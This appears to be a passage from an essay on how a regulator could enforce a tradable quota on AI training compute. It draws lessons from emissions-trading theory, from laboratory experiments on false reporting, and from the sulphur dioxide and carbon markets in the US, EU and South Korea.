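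The quota should have cut the firm's use by 2.93 units but cuts it by only 0.87, so about 70% of the reduction is lost. If every firm can hide compute this cheaply, nobody will pay more than 0.002 for an allowance. The market price will then fall to that level, and honest firms will also raise their use to 9.13 units.

The example assumes that each hidden unit costs the same, but large gaps between reported and actual use are usually easier to find than small ones. Suppose hiding the first unit costs Tern $3 on average, the second $6, the third $9 and the fourth $12. If allowances cost $10, Tern will hide three units and buy allowances for the rest of its excess. If the regulator doubles its audits, raising these costs to $6, $12 and so on, Tern will hide only one unit and buy two more allowances. It won't use less compute, because the last unit it uses still costs $10.

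Total use falls only when many firms start buying and push up the price. At a price of $13, Tern will cut its use but also go back to hiding a second unit. A crackdown on one small developer would therefore do little to enforce the cap, because that developer would buy allowances from other firms, which would then hide more of their own use.

Arun Malik showed in 1990 that random audits have no direct effect on how much a permit-trading firm pollutes. Murphy and Stranlund (2006), in *Direct and market effects of enforcing emissions trading programs*, tested this result and the price effect with students at the University of Massachusetts. In 27 sessions, groups of eight produced an imaginary good and traded permits to make it. They could produce more than their permits covered, but a computer audited each student with a known probability of 35% or 70% and fined any excess it found. The students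 filed no reports, so the experiment did not test false reporting.

Tougher enforcement directly reduced the average violation by 1.66 units. It also raised the permit price by $2.56, which added 0.31 units back, so the net reduction was 1.35. The price effect cancelled 18% of the direct effect, much less than the 58% that Murphy and Stranlund had calculated for a perfectly competitive market. Subjects produced less under tougher enforcement, but only because permits cost more, as Malik's result implied.

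### Limits on raising the sanction

The firm's calculation depends only on the product of q and G, so a regulator can make up for fewer audits with a larger sanction. A 10% chance of paying $100 costs the same on average as a 1% chance of paying $1,000. Audits are expensive and fines cost society little, so the cheapest policy in theory is to audit rarely and set the fine as high as possible. Gary Becker made this argument about crime in 1968, and *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) restates it as a short proof. If the fine is below the maximum, the regulator can raise it and spend less on audits without changing anyone's behaviour.

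Murphy and Stranlund compared frequent audits and small fines with rare audits and large fines, keeping the expected fine the same. They found no significant difference in prices, production or violations. But they ran each version only three times for each way of allocating permits, so they could easily have missed a real difference. When permits were scarce, the subjects with the most to gain from production exceeded their permits by an average of 3.05 units under frequent audits and 1.86 under large fines.

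In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the maximum sanction is whatever the offender owns. That limit matters most for large lies. Suppose the regulator can recover at most $2,000 from Tern, with G at $100 and q at 0.1. If Tern hides 50 units, it saves $500 in allowances. Should auditors find all 50, it will owe $5,000 but pay only $2,000, which makes the average cost of the lie $200. Raising G to $1,000 would change nothing. If W is the most that the regulator can recover and h is the number of hidden units, deterrence requires:

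q × W ≥ p × h

With these figures, the condition fails once Tern hides more than 20 units. A legal cap on the total fine has the same effect as limited assets, and so does renting the secret machines through a subsidiary that owns nothing. A regulator could avoid part of the problem by making the parent company liable, suspending the firm's right to train models or prosecuting executives.

Kaplow and Shavell's own contribution concerns people who confess. In their model, someone who reports a harmful act pays a smaller, certain sum instead of risking the full sanction. If the smaller sum is no more than the expected sanction, everyone who commits the act will report it. The authority deters just as many people as before and spends less, because it doesn't have to investigate those who confess. For a quota, the penalty for an admitted excess plays the part of the smaller sum, which suggests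 an order for all the amounts:

p ≤ f ≤ qG

If p is $10, q is 0.1 and G is $300, f could be anywhere from $10 to $30. A regulator that wants honest reports in a bad year should therefore keep the excess-use penalty fairly modest and reserve severe penalties for false reports.

The saving on audits is harder to achieve under a quota. In the basic model, a person has either committed the act or not, so a confession leaves nothing more to audit. Under a quota, however, Tern could admit to ten excess units and hide another twenty, so the regulator would have to keep auditing firms that had already confessed. Pollution policy also gives some reason for caution. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) examines a US policy that encourages companies to audit themselves and disclose what they find. The disclosed violations were relatively minor and more often concerned reporting rules than emissions.

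### Which firms to audit

In a permit market, the gain from hiding a unit is the allowance price, which is the same for every firm. Stranlund and Chavez (2000), in *Effective Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System with a Self-Reporting Requirement*, conclude from this that a regulator in a competitive market doesn't need to monitor some firms more closely than others, though regulators with small budgets like to concentrate on the most likely offenders.

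*A laboratory investigation of compliance behavior under tradable emissions rights* (Murphy and Stranlund, 2007) found that when subjects could trade permits, those with more to gain from production didn't commit larger violations. Likely permit buyers did violate more than likely sellers, mainly because some experienced sellers complied fully. Yet tougher enforcement reduced violations by about the same amount in both groups, so auditing buyers more often would have caught more offenders without doing more to protect the cap. When the experimenters banned trading, subjects who valued production more violated more and also responded more to enforcement, so targeting them made sense.

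A compute market would probably have a few very large buyers, which weakens the case for treating every firm alike. Chavez and Stranlund (2003) extend the enforcement model to a market where one dominant firm can influence the permit price. Suppose Tern needs 50 allowances at $10 each, and each allowance it doesn't buy lowers the price by five cents. Hiding one unit of use saves it the $10 allowance and another $2.45 on the remaining 49. With q at 0.1, the sanction would have to reach $124.50 to deter this, compared with $100 for a firm that can't affect the price.

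Firms also differ in how easily auditors can see what they do. Suppose the regulator wants a 10% chance of detecting hidden use. If an audit finds hidden use half the time at a developer that rents from a well-known cloud company, the regulator needs a 20% chance of auditing that developer. At a developer with its own data centres, where an audit might succeed only one time in five, it would need a 50% chance. These audit rates would give both firms the same incentive to report honestly.

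Regulators can also target firms based on their past behaviour. In a model that Winston Harrington published in 1988, the regulator puts firms into two groups. Firms in the first group face few audits and low fines. A firm caught breaking the rules moves to the second group, where audits are more frequent and fines are higher, and it returns only after it passes an audit. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *Emissions variability in tradable permit markets with imperfect enforcement and banking*, used this system in an experiment at Purdue University. Firms in the first group faced a 30% chance of an audit and a fine of 60 experimental dollars per unit, while those in the second faced a 50% chance and a fine of 150.

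The expected fine is 18 per unit in the first group and 75 in the second. One might expect firms in the second group to cheat whenever a permit costs more than 75, but compliance there also earns a chance to return to the first group, where cheating is cheaper. Harrington's formula for the highest price at which a firm in the second group should comply is:

q₂F₂ + q₂β(q₂F₂ − q₁F₁)/(1 − β(1 − q₁))

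F is the fine in each group, q is the chance of an audit, and β is the weight the firm gives to the next period. Cason and Gangadharan used die rolls to decide when the experiment ended, so β was five-sixths, the chance of another period. The formula gives a deterrent of 75 + 57, or 132. The 57 comes from the threat of staying in the second group and requires no increase in fines.

Harrington's system achieves this by tolerating cheating in the first group. At any permit price between 18 and 132, a firm's best strategy is to cheat in the first group and comply in the second. Over the long run, a firm that did this would spend about five periods out of eight in the first group and break the rules in all of them. A government that wants to limit electricity use might accept that much cheating, but accepting it would make much less sense for a government that fears a single dangerous training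 run.

Real subjects responded in the expected direction, and compliance was about 28 percentage points higher in the second group. In a separate laboratory test of Harrington's idea, *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) found that compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. Keeping up the threat can also be expensive. Shimshack and Ward (2019) note that a regulator has to penalize frequent violators often to remain credible with them, whereas a threat against a firm that rarely offends costs little to maintain.

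### When the check is imprecise

Auditors in these experiments never made mistakes, but an outside estimate of compute use would have a margin of error. Suppose a verifier estimates use from electricity records with a standard error of 5%, and the regulator acts only when the estimate is more than 10% above the firm's report. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of estimates will fall within 5% of the truth.

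An honest firm will exceed this threshold by chance about 2% of the time. A firm that hides 5% of its use will exceed it about 16% of the time, and one that hides 10% will exceed it half the time. The table shows the results for other thresholds. Both the hidden share and the threshold are percentages of the firm's actual use.

| Share of use that the firm hides | Regulator acts above 5% | Acts above 10% | Acts above 15% |
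|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| 10% | 84% | 50% | 16% |
| 20% | 99.9% | 98% | 84% |

A lower threshold catches more firms that underreport but also accuses more honest ones. The regulator can reduce both errors only by measuring more accurately. With a standard error of 2.5%, it could act when its estimate exceeds a firm's report by more than 5%, still accuse only 2% of honest firms, and catch half of those underreporting by 5%. Averaging four independent estimates, each with a standard error of 5%, would achieve the same accuracy. It wouldn't help if all four used the same wrong conversion rate for a new chip.

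Wrongful penalties also weaken deterrence, because an honest firm can no longer be sure of avoiding punishment. What deters a lie is the increase in the chance of a penalty. Suppose the regulator checks every firm, acts above 10% and charges a fixed sum, S, to any firm over the threshold. Tern has used 100 units, and allowances cost $10. By hiding five units, it saves $50 and raises its chance of a penalty from 2.3% to 15.9%. To deter this, the regulator needs:

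S ≥ 50/(0.159 − 0.023)

which is about $368. If Tern hides only one unit, it saves $10 but raises its chance of a penalty by just 1.3 percentage points, so S has to be about $760. At that level, an honest firm would lose an average of $17 a year to wrongful penalties. Small lies are hard to deter because they look so much like errors. If every firm hid 5% of its use and nobody stopped them, 1,000 allowances would cover about 1,053 units.

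Honest firms might protect themselves by reporting more compute than they used. If Tern overstated its use by five units, its chance of a wrongful penalty would fall from 2.3% to about 0.1%, and the extra allowances would cost $50. Overstating would be worthwhile once S passed roughly $2,300. The cap would still hold, but Tern would be wasting allowances because the regulator's measurements were poor.

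Where joining is voluntary, as with an international agreement, the risk of penalizing honest developers also limits how large a fine can be. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* gives a simple formula for this limit. It is a weak source, a draft that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its ban on AI-written posts, but the algebra is easy to check. In its invented example, developers who cheat have a 50% chance of being fined and honest developers have a 6% chance. The fine must be at least 1.02 units of money to deter cheating and at most 4.67 to keep honest developers from leaving. If honest developers had a 12% chance of being fined, the range would shrink to between 1.18 and 2.33.

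The best use of an imprecise estimate is probably to choose which firms to investigate. Suppose 45 out of 50 firms are honest and five hide 10% of their use. With a 10% threshold, the regulator would expect to flag two or three of the cheats and one honest firm, so nearly a third of the flagged firms would be honest. If it charged penalties on the estimate alone, it would soon lose the trust of firms whose cooperation it needed. If it instead audited each flagged firm's records and machines, the honest firm would usually suffer only the inconvenience of the audit.

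### Saved allowances and false reports

Banking gives a firm a reason to lie even when it has enough allowances, since each hidden unit leaves it with one more to save. Stranlund, Costello and Chavez worked out what a regulator has to do about this, and Stranlund, Murphy and Spraggon (2011), in *An experimental analysis of compliance in dynamic emissions markets*, set out their conditions and tested them. In the model, a firm that admits a shortage pays f for each missing unit and also gives up an allowance next year. If an audit reveals a false report, the firm pays a separate fine, g, for each hidden unit and surrenders the missing allowance. With p′ for next year's allowance price in today's money, honest behaviour needs the following:

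- A firm with enough allowances reports truthfully if p′ ≤ q(g + p′).
- A firm that is short reports truthfully if f + p′ ≤ q(g + f + p′).
- A truthful firm buys enough allowances if p − p′ < f.

G is everything the firm pays for a discovered unit, which is the total in brackets. If next year's price is $10 and q is 0.1, G needs to be $100 for a firm with enough allowances, and $400 for a firm that is short if f is $30, as in the earlier table.

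The third condition can be met with a surprisingly small penalty, because a firm that must make up its shortage next year gains only a delay by falling short. If an allowance costs $10 today and next year's price is worth $9.50 in today's money, any penalty above 50 cents is enough to make a truthful firm buy now. A $30 penalty is sixty times that minimum, and it makes lying more attractive to a firm that is already short. If next year's price is again $10, cutting f from $30 to $1 would reduce the required G from $400 to $110.

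A compute regulator should set the penalty somewhat higher than this, because the condition works only if firms expect to need allowances next year. In the last year of a system, f has to exceed the full allowance price, because the debt can't be collected later. A firm that sees a 40% chance of repeal would treat next year's $10 allowance as worth $6, so f would have to be above $4. The same problem arises if a developer expects to run out of money, or if the cap is about to grow quickly and make allowances cheap.

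Laboratory markets suggest that banking encourages false reports. In their experiment with two audit groups, Cason and Gangadharan allowed banking in eight of sixteen sessions. In each session, eight students planned their emissions, received a random shock of up to two units in either direction, and could then trade again before reporting. Banking made prices much steadier. When the shocks were independent, the average permit price moved by 6 experimental dollars after a shock with banking and by 18 without it. When the shocks tended to go the same way for all subjects, the price moved by 11 with banking and 28 without it.

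But compliance was about 11 percentage points lower with banking than without it. Average emissions exceeded the cap of 32 units in all eight sessions with banking and in half of those without it. Cason and Gangadharan found this somewhat puzzling, because subjects without banking could also have gained from a false report by selling the surplus permits in the same period. They contrast this with a 2003 model by Robert Innes in which banking reduces non-compliance. Their subjects paid the same fine rate for false reports as for missing permits, so the experiment can't show what would happen if the regulator punished false reports more severely than missing permits.

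Stranlund, Murphy and Spraggon set separate fines for missing permits and unreported units in an experiment with 72 students. Groups of eight produced an imaginary good over six periods. Each group received 68 permits in each of the first three periods and only 16 in each of the last three, so subjects had a strong reason to save permits. With perfect compliance, permits should have cost $74 to $79. The fine for each missing permit was just $20 in the first five periods and $100 in the last, while the fine for each unreported unit was $60 throughout. The chance of an audit was 70% under strong enforcement and 35% under weak enforcement, with 1,200 individual decisions under each.

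| Type of violation | Strong enforcement | Weak enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| False report | 8.25% of decisions | 27.42% of decisions |
| Too few permits | 4.08% of decisions | 8.42% of decisions |

Under strong enforcement, subjects held enough permits about 96% of the time, even though the fine for a missing permit was roughly a quarter of the permit price. Halving the audits more than tripled the rate of false reports. Weak enforcement still looked fairly successful because most subjects held a permit for every unit they reported, but actual production was higher than reported. In the first half of a run, groups of the most experienced subjects made about six more units per period than the roughly 41 that groups made when cheating was impossible. Subjects still saved permits for the lean periods, so a working market and ample savings don't prove that the reports are true.

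Subjects also lied less than the expected-cost model predicts. Stranlund and colleagues put the gain from a lie under weak enforcement at about three times its expected cost, but they used a fine of $42.43, the minimum their theory required, instead of the $60 that subjects faced. At $60 and a permit price of about $70, a lie brought an expected gain of $45.50 and an expected fine of $21, a ratio of just over two. Subjects still told the truth in nearly three-quarters of their decisions.

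The experiment supports low excess-use penalties, since $20 was enough when audits were frequent. It gives no direct evidence that high penalties produce false reports, because the excess-use penalty was the same under strong and weak enforcement. None of the other permit-market experiments described here raised that penalty while holding the fine for false reports constant, so the claim that a regulator can cause underreporting by raising the excess-use penalty alone still depends on the arithmetic.

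### What student subjects can and cannot show

Experiments like these are good at isolating one cause. The researchers knew what each subject had produced, which no regulator knows about a real firm, and they could change the audit rate while holding everything else constant. The differences between treatments are therefore more useful than the levels. A regulator could reasonably expect false reports to rise when audits become rarer, but these results don't justify a forecast that 27% of AI developers' reports will be false.

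The students in the two banking experiments earned about $25 a session, knew their chance of an audit and could not hide a violation from an audit. A large developer could spend millions of dollars on making its hidden compute harder to find, or on lawyers to challenge the evidence. It might also calculate the gains from lying more carefully than a student with a few minutes to decide, which would bring its behavior closer to the expected-cost model. On the other hand, the students traded neutral "coupons" or production permits and risked neither public anger nor prison. They could also cheat without telling anyone, whereas a developer would need engineers to install the hidden machines and accountants to pay for them, any of whom could report the violation.

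## Sulphur dioxide and carbon markets: metered emissions, fixed penalties and banked allowances

The students in the laboratory markets could lie on a form, but they had no meters to tamper with. Power stations and factories do, and they have traded pollution allowances for real money since 1995. In the American and European markets, firms hand in allowances for nearly all the emissions they report. The penalties may not be the reason, because most of these firms had plenty of allowances in most years. The record also leaves out any emissions that nobody measured or calculated.

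### Charging for missing data

The US Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues a capped number of allowances, and a plant needs one for each ton it emits. Coal plants must also run meters in their chimneys that continuously record the concentration of sulphur dioxide and the flow of gas. Multiplying the two gives the plant's hourly emissions.

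The plant owns and maintains these meters, so a breakdown during a week of high emissions could save it money. US regulations deal with this by replacing the missing readings with a substitute figure, which gets higher as the gap gets longer and as the meter's overall record gets worse. The procedure is in *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, part of the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations.

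Suppose that a plant's meter reads 400 parts per million just before and just after a breakdown. Over the previous 720 hours of valid data, a tenth of its readings were above 550, a twentieth were above 600, and the highest was 700. The most its fuel could ever produce is 1,500. The plant would then have to report these concentrations for the missing hours:

| Share of hours with valid data | Short gap | Long gap |
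|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 400 (up to 24 hours) | 550 |
| 90% to 95% | 400 (up to 8 hours) | 600 |
| 80% to 90% | 700 | 700 |
| Below 80% | 1,500 | 1,500 |

What the plant gains from a missing hour is:

gain = allowance price × (actual emissions − substituted emissions)

A plant that really emits 450 parts per million loses from every long gap in its meter readings. With a very unreliable meter, it would need more than three times as many allowances as its true emissions require. The regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone broke the meter on purpose. It also doesn't have to know what the plant emitted, which auditors struggle to establish in most models of underreporting.

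The rule is weakest for short gaps. A plant could turn off its pollution controls and its meter together for 24 hours, emit 1,500 parts per million, and report 400. But each gap also lowers the share of valid hours, so in a year of 8,760 hours the plant could do this about 18 times before it fell below 95%. It would then have hidden about 12% of its emissions, assuming that gas flow was constant and nobody noticed the pattern. The rule therefore removes most of the gain from a broken meter, but an inspector still has to check suspicious short gaps.

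A meter that works but reads too low leaves no gap in the data, so the regulations count only quality-assured hours as valid. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) treats an "out-of-control" meter like one that isn't operating, so a failed test also triggers substitution. A plant can avoid the substitute figures by switching to a certified backup meter, which gives it a reason to buy one.

A compute regulator could copy much of this. Suppose Tern has a data centre with 1,000 chips, of which 600 are busy in an average hour. If an hour of usage records goes missing, Tern would need allowances for 1,000 GPU-hours instead of 600. Losing the logs would cost it money, so it would pay for backup logging without being ordered to. The rule could also cover new data centres, since the eCFR requires the maximum potential figure where a plant has no valid history.

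But the regulator could apply the maximum only to a data centre it knew about, and only if it had a correct count of the chips inside. Nobody can run a coal plant in secret, because it has a chimney, a railway line for its fuel and a grid connection. Large AI data centres are about as conspicuous, but a few thousand chips rented abroad through another company are harder to spot.

### A penalty that hardly anyone had to pay

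Under the Acid Rain Program, a plant without enough allowances at the end of the year owes a fixed penalty for each uncovered ton, with no trial or inquiry into its motives. The penalty was $2,000 per ton in 1990 and rises with inflation. According to PolicyRisk's *EPA Hikes Fines for Polluting Power Plants* (2025), it was about $5,053 for 2025 and is about $5,200 for 2026. The plant must also make up the missing allowances from a later year's supply.

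In the late 1990s, allowances mostly cost between $100 and $200, so falling short was at least ten times as expensive as buying. A penalty backed by a make-good rule doesn't need to be nearly that large, but its size ensured that no plausible jump in the allowance price could make paying the penalty cheaper than buying allowances.

Compliance was close to perfect, but that is little evidence of whether a smaller penalty would have worked, because most plants could have complied without buying any allowances. In 1995, the first year, the plants emitted about 5.3 million tons and received about 8.7 million allowances. Their surplus did depend on the meters, because without reliable readings nobody could have told a plant that had cut its emissions from one that had merely reported less.

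A later US programme for sulphur dioxide shows the same pattern. According to EPA figures, plants in its first group of states reported 518,858 tons of emissions, held allowances for every reported ton, and had 6.6 million allowances left in the bank, enough for nearly 13 years at the same rate. The second group's bank would last 47 years, also by EPA figures. With so many spare allowances, a plant had almost nothing to gain from exceeding its holdings or underreporting its emissions.

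A plant that falsified its data risked prosecution as well as the penalty for excess emissions. J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *Part 77 excess emissions* (2025) shows that the rules on excess emissions leave the government's other enforcement powers under the Clean Air Act in place. These include prosecution for false statements. According to the text reproduced by J. J. Keller, a named representative of each plant must also certify every year, after questioning the people who run it, whether the plant held enough allowances. An AI developer could name such a person just as easily, and an executive who could be prosecuted may take more care over a report than one whose company could only be fined.

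### How power companies spent their savings

Plants could bank sulphur dioxide allowances without limit, and by the end of 1999 they had saved about 11.6 million. They knew the rules would tighten in 2000, when the programme would expand to most large fossil-fuel plants, and early cuts were cheap because low-sulphur coal had become easier to get.

Plants then used the bank roughly as its designers intended. In 2000, they emitted about 11.2 million tons but received only about 10 million new allowances, and covered the difference with banked ones. By 2005 the bank was down to around 6 million. This worked well for acid rain, because sulphur held back in 1996 had several fewer years to damage lakes and forests. A similar bank would be much more worrying for a quota on dangerous training runs, because it could let compute use exceed each year's new allowances for several years in a row, as sulphur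 emissions did.

New regulations then destabilised the value of banked allowances. In 2005, the EPA announced that many plants would have to surrender two allowances per ton if they used allowances issued from 2010. Older allowances would keep their full value, and the price rose above $1,500 by the end of the year. A court ruled against the plan in 2008, and the programme that replaced it issued its own allowances and didn't accept the old ones. Plants also burned less coal and installed more controls. EPA's *2024 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2024) records a single bidder, who bought all 125,000 allowances offered for immediate use, at two cents each, or $2,500 in total.

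At that price, plants have almost no reason to fall short, so a penalty of over $5,000 a ton deters almost nothing. The collapse also suggests that expected changes in the law can undermine banking. A developer that expected Congress to replace its compute quota in a few years would want to use its banked allowances quickly, whatever the banking rules allowed.

### Europe measures most of its carbon without meters

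The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005 with a penalty of €40 for each tonne emitted without an allowance. The penalty rose to €100 in 2008 and now increases with inflation. Firms that fall short must also surrender the missing allowances. Member states have to publish the names of these firms, which may bother a large company more than the fine.

The EU relies much less on continuous meters than the United States does. In 2024, only 274 installations, or 3.2%, used them, according to the European Commission's report *The functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025). Most of the others calculated their emissions, typically from the amount of fuel they burned and its carbon content. An official has to approve each installation's monitoring plan, so operators can't pick whichever method gives the lowest figure that year.

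Good records can replace a meter when an independent source can confirm them. For example, a regulator can check the coal use a power station reports against its fuel supplier's bills. The equivalent for compute would be an electricity bill, but this would be a less precise check. A ton of coal of a given quality releases nearly the same amount of carbon wherever it burns, while the amount of computation from a megawatt-hour depends on the chips and how well the developer uses them.

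Each European firm's report also goes to an accredited verifier. *Technical information* (2025), published by the European Commission with its report, lists 94 verifiers accredited for installations and 17 for aircraft operators in 2024. One was suspended and none had lost its accreditation. That could mean verifiers were careful, or that national authorities seldom looked closely at their work. The authorities' own checks varied widely. Sweden analysed 5% of installations' emissions reports in detail, Germany 27%, and Norway and Poland all of them.

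Officials across all countries rejected 37 verified reports, out of roughly 8,700 installations. They also substituted their own estimates for missing or unsatisfactory figures at 62 installations. These estimates must err on the high side, so they work much like the American missing-data rule. A compute regulator could also use high estimates when a developer files late or a verifier refuses to approve its report.

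The Commission reports that, for 2024, operators responsible for over 99% of emissions from power, industry and aviation met their obligations on time. Nine countries fined 31 installations for having too few allowances. Penalties for breaches of emissions obligations, which also cover other offences, totalled €476.5 million. Even if all of that had been for missing allowances, at €100 a tonne, the shortfall would be less than 4.8 million tonnes, or under 0.5% of emissions from power and industry.

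These figures all refer to reported emissions, so the 99% is evidence that firms surrender allowances for what they report, but it doesn't measure how accurate the reports are.

The EU also punishes the two offences separately, though this was largely unplanned. Nordzucker, a German sugar producer, had surrendered enough allowances to cover the emissions in its verified report, but the report later turned out to be too low. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the €100 penalty doesn't apply automatically in this situation and left the punishment to national law. In one country, a firm might therefore pay less for a false report than for a shortage it reported accurately, while in another it might face criminal charges. According to the Commission, eight countries allow prison sentences for operators of installations.

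Six countries also stop installations with irregularities from selling their allowances, a safeguard that would suit a compute quota well. It is close to freezing a surplus until someone has checked the report behind it, although it applies only after an official has found a reason for suspicion.

### Why first-phase allowances became worthless

The EU ran its market from 2005 to 2007 as a trial phase. Firms could save allowances from one year to the next within the phase, but almost none could carry them into 2008. This had a strange effect on the price. At the end of 2007, an allowance would be worth nothing to a firm that had enough of them. To a firm that was short, it would save a €40 penalty and the cost of a second-phase allowance. Before the end, a trader who didn't mind risk would therefore pay:

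price = chance of an overall shortage × (penalty + price of a second-phase allowance)

If second-phase allowances cost €20, the total in brackets is €60. A first-phase price of €30, roughly the market price in April 2006, would then imply a 50% chance of a shortage. That month, the first verified figures showed that firms had emitted less in 2005 than governments had expected. The price fell by about half within days and to a few cents by late 2007, while allowances for 2008 still cost around €20.

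The surplus came from generous free allocations, and the ban on carrying allowances forward made it worthless. Raising the penalty would have had almost no effect by then, because the formula multiplies the penalty by the chance of a shortage, which was close to zero. For a compute regulator, the episode shows how much a verified total can move the market. A few large developers would know their own use months before the regulator published anything, and they could trade on that knowledge.

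The EU allowed banking from 2008, and unused allowances accumulated. Industrial output fell in the recession that followed, and firms also bought cheap foreign carbon credits. By 2013 they held a surplus of 2.1 billion allowances, which was about a full year's supply and far more than the surplus of the trial phase. The price stayed above zero because firms expected to need the allowances later. In 2015 it was well below €10 (Budín 2026, *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn*). Banking kept the surplus valuable, but it also let one bad forecast affect the market for more than a decade.

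### Taking back the surplus through the auctions

The EU's remedy was the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019. It changes how many new allowances governments auction and leaves firms' banked allowances alone. Each year the Commission calculates the number of allowances in circulation. If the total is above 1,096 million, the Commission withholds 24% of that number from future auctions and puts them in the reserve. The total for 2024 was 1,148 million, so the Commission withheld about 276 million.

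When the surplus is smaller and falls between the two thresholds, the Commission withholds the amount above 833 million allowances. The 2025 surplus was 1,023 million, as Budín reports, and the Commission will withhold 190,494,202 allowances over the year from September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* (2026). Within this range, each extra allowance that firms save therefore removes one from the next auctions. When supplies run low, the reserve releases allowances again.

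This arrangement can also offset the effect of false reports on supply. Suppose a firm hides a million tonnes and keeps the million allowances it should have surrendered. The Commission's figure for the surplus rises by a million. If the surplus is between the thresholds, the next auctions also shrink by a million, so the false report adds nothing to the total supply. Above the upper threshold, the auctions would shrink by 240,000 in the first year. The firm still profits at the expense of auction buyers, who pay a higher price. But a compute regulator with a similar reserve could limit the damage from false reports it never discovered.

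The correction lasts only if the withheld allowances never return, and the EU has been revising its rules on cancelling them. Since 2023, it has cancelled whatever the reserve holds above 400 million, more than 3 billion allowances in total. In April 2026, the Commission proposed to stop the cancellations and keep the allowances as a buffer (Enerdata, *EU Commission seeks to reinforce ETS stability with MSR changes*, 2026). In October, negotiators agreed to raise the cancellation threshold to 700 million. *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold* (Kefeli, 2026) reports that they were worried about shortages after the mid-2030s. The European Parliament approved the agreement on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions (Votemap, *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*).

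Emissions continued to fall in 2025, by around 2% overall and 3.3% in industry, according to Commission figures in The Brussels Times' *EU greenhouse gas emissions fell in 2025, but nine countries lagged behind* (2026). Emissions from power and industry have halved since 2005. The penalty can't explain much of the decline, because a firm can avoid it by buying allowances instead of cutting emissions. The cap, the allowance price, and support for wind and solar power gave firms reasons to cut, and the monitoring rules provided the emissions figures needed for trading.

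### Korea ties its penalty to the price

South Korea opened its carbon market in 2015 with a penalty tied to the allowance price. A firm pays up to three times the year's average price for each missing tonne, with a ceiling of 100,000 won. The detection probability needed to deter a firm from hiding emissions is the allowance price divided by what the firm pays for each discovered tonne. A penalty of three times the price has the advantage of keeping this probability at one-third. With a fixed penalty, the regulator must catch a larger share of hidden emissions when the price rises. The table compares the markets, assuming that a firm caught hiding a tonne pays only the standard penalty and, in the United States and the EU, surrenders the missing allowance. Prices are rounded.

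| Market | Allowance price | Cost of a discovered ton or tonne | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, late 1990s | $150 | $2,650 | 6% |
| EU, early 2006 | €30 | €70 | 43% |
| EU, 2026, ignoring inflation | €70 | €170 | 41% |
| Korea, below the ceiling | Any price | Three times the price | 33% |
| Korea, at 40,000 won | 40,000 won | 100,000 won | 40% |

The American penalty was high enough that it could have deterred cheating even with poor detection, and the emissions meters were excellent anyway. The European and Korean penalties are small relative to the allowance price, so if firms there report honestly, it is probably because of the records, the verifiers and the threat of heavier punishment for fraud. A compute regulator should be wary of copying the amount of a fine from another market. A fine that looks enormous when allowances are cheap could be a poor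 deterrent two years later if their price rises, and the price of computing has already moved by more than half within a month.

Linking the penalty to the allowance price has two drawbacks. First, the penalty rises with the price, so it can't hold the price down. Korea's ceiling on the penalty solves this, but when allowances trade at 40,000 won, roughly their peak around 2020, it also reduces the penalty from 3 times the price to 2.5 times. Second, the regulator needs a reliable average price. If five developers made three trades in a year, one of them could shift the average by selling a few allowances cheaply to a friendly buyer.

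When a firm reports a shortage honestly, requiring it to make up the missing allowances achieves most of what linking the penalty to the allowance price would. Europe's fixed €100 penalty would normally be enough even if allowances rose to €120, because a firm that fell short would still owe the allowance. The price link is more valuable against false reports, because a firm that files one expects never to surrender the allowance.

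### When firms would not sell

Korea's more serious problem was that firms with spare allowances kept them. The government gave out all allowances free in the first phase, from 2015 to 2017, and held no regular auctions, so a firm that was short had to buy from another firm, and few were willing to sell. Companies didn't know how many allowances they would receive in the next phase, and they could see that buying would be difficult if they ran out.

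Some arithmetic shows how little fear it takes to freeze a market like this. A firm can sell a spare allowance today for the market price, p. If it keeps the allowance and then finds itself short with nobody selling, the allowance saves it a penalty of 3p. If it doesn't need the allowance, it can bank it, and the banked allowance is worth perhaps 0.9p in today's money. With π as the chance of being caught short, keeping the allowance is better when:

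3π + 0.9(1 − π) > 1

This holds for any π above about 5%. Without banking, the unused allowance would be worth nothing, and π would have to exceed 33%. A penalty meant to make firms cover their emissions can therefore encourage them to hoard allowances, especially when they can bank them without limit. Hoarding also leaves fewer allowances for sale, which gives other firms more reason to hoard.

The government sold some allowances from its own reserve and then restricted banking. First it reduced the next allocation of firms that had saved more than a modest amount. In the second phase, it tied the amount a firm could bank to the amount it had sold. If the limit is m times a firm's net sales, a firm with a surplus of S has to sell at least:

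S/(1 + m)

With a multiple of three, the firm must sell a quarter of its surplus to save the rest, and with a multiple of one, it must sell half. Using net sales prevents the firm from selling allowances and immediately buying them back, although it could still sell them to a company it secretly controlled.

The limits on banking got allowances onto the market, but often at the wrong time. Firms with a surplus rushed to sell before the deadline, and prices slumped in some years. The government later loosened the rule. Unlike the European reserve, a limit on banking forces each firm to act, so its success depends on there being enough buyers that year.

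A compute market would be thin, like Korea's carbon market, but its traders would compete more directly. A Korean steelmaker can sell allowances to a power company without helping a competitor, whereas an AI developer that sells to another developer is usually helping one. Suppose Tern values a spare allowance at $10 but expects to lose $4 of business if a rival uses it to improve a competing model. Tern won't sell for less than $14. The rival must pay that much, do without, or hide a unit of use, and hiding is now 40% more profitable than it would have been at $10.

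Tern might refuse to sell at any price if it thought a shortage would drive a smaller rival out of the business. Limits linked to sales would help a little, but two large developers could meet them by trading with each other. Regular auctions with a cap on what any one bidder can buy would probably help more, because small developers could get allowances without buying them from competitors.

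## India and China: false pollution reports and what reduced them

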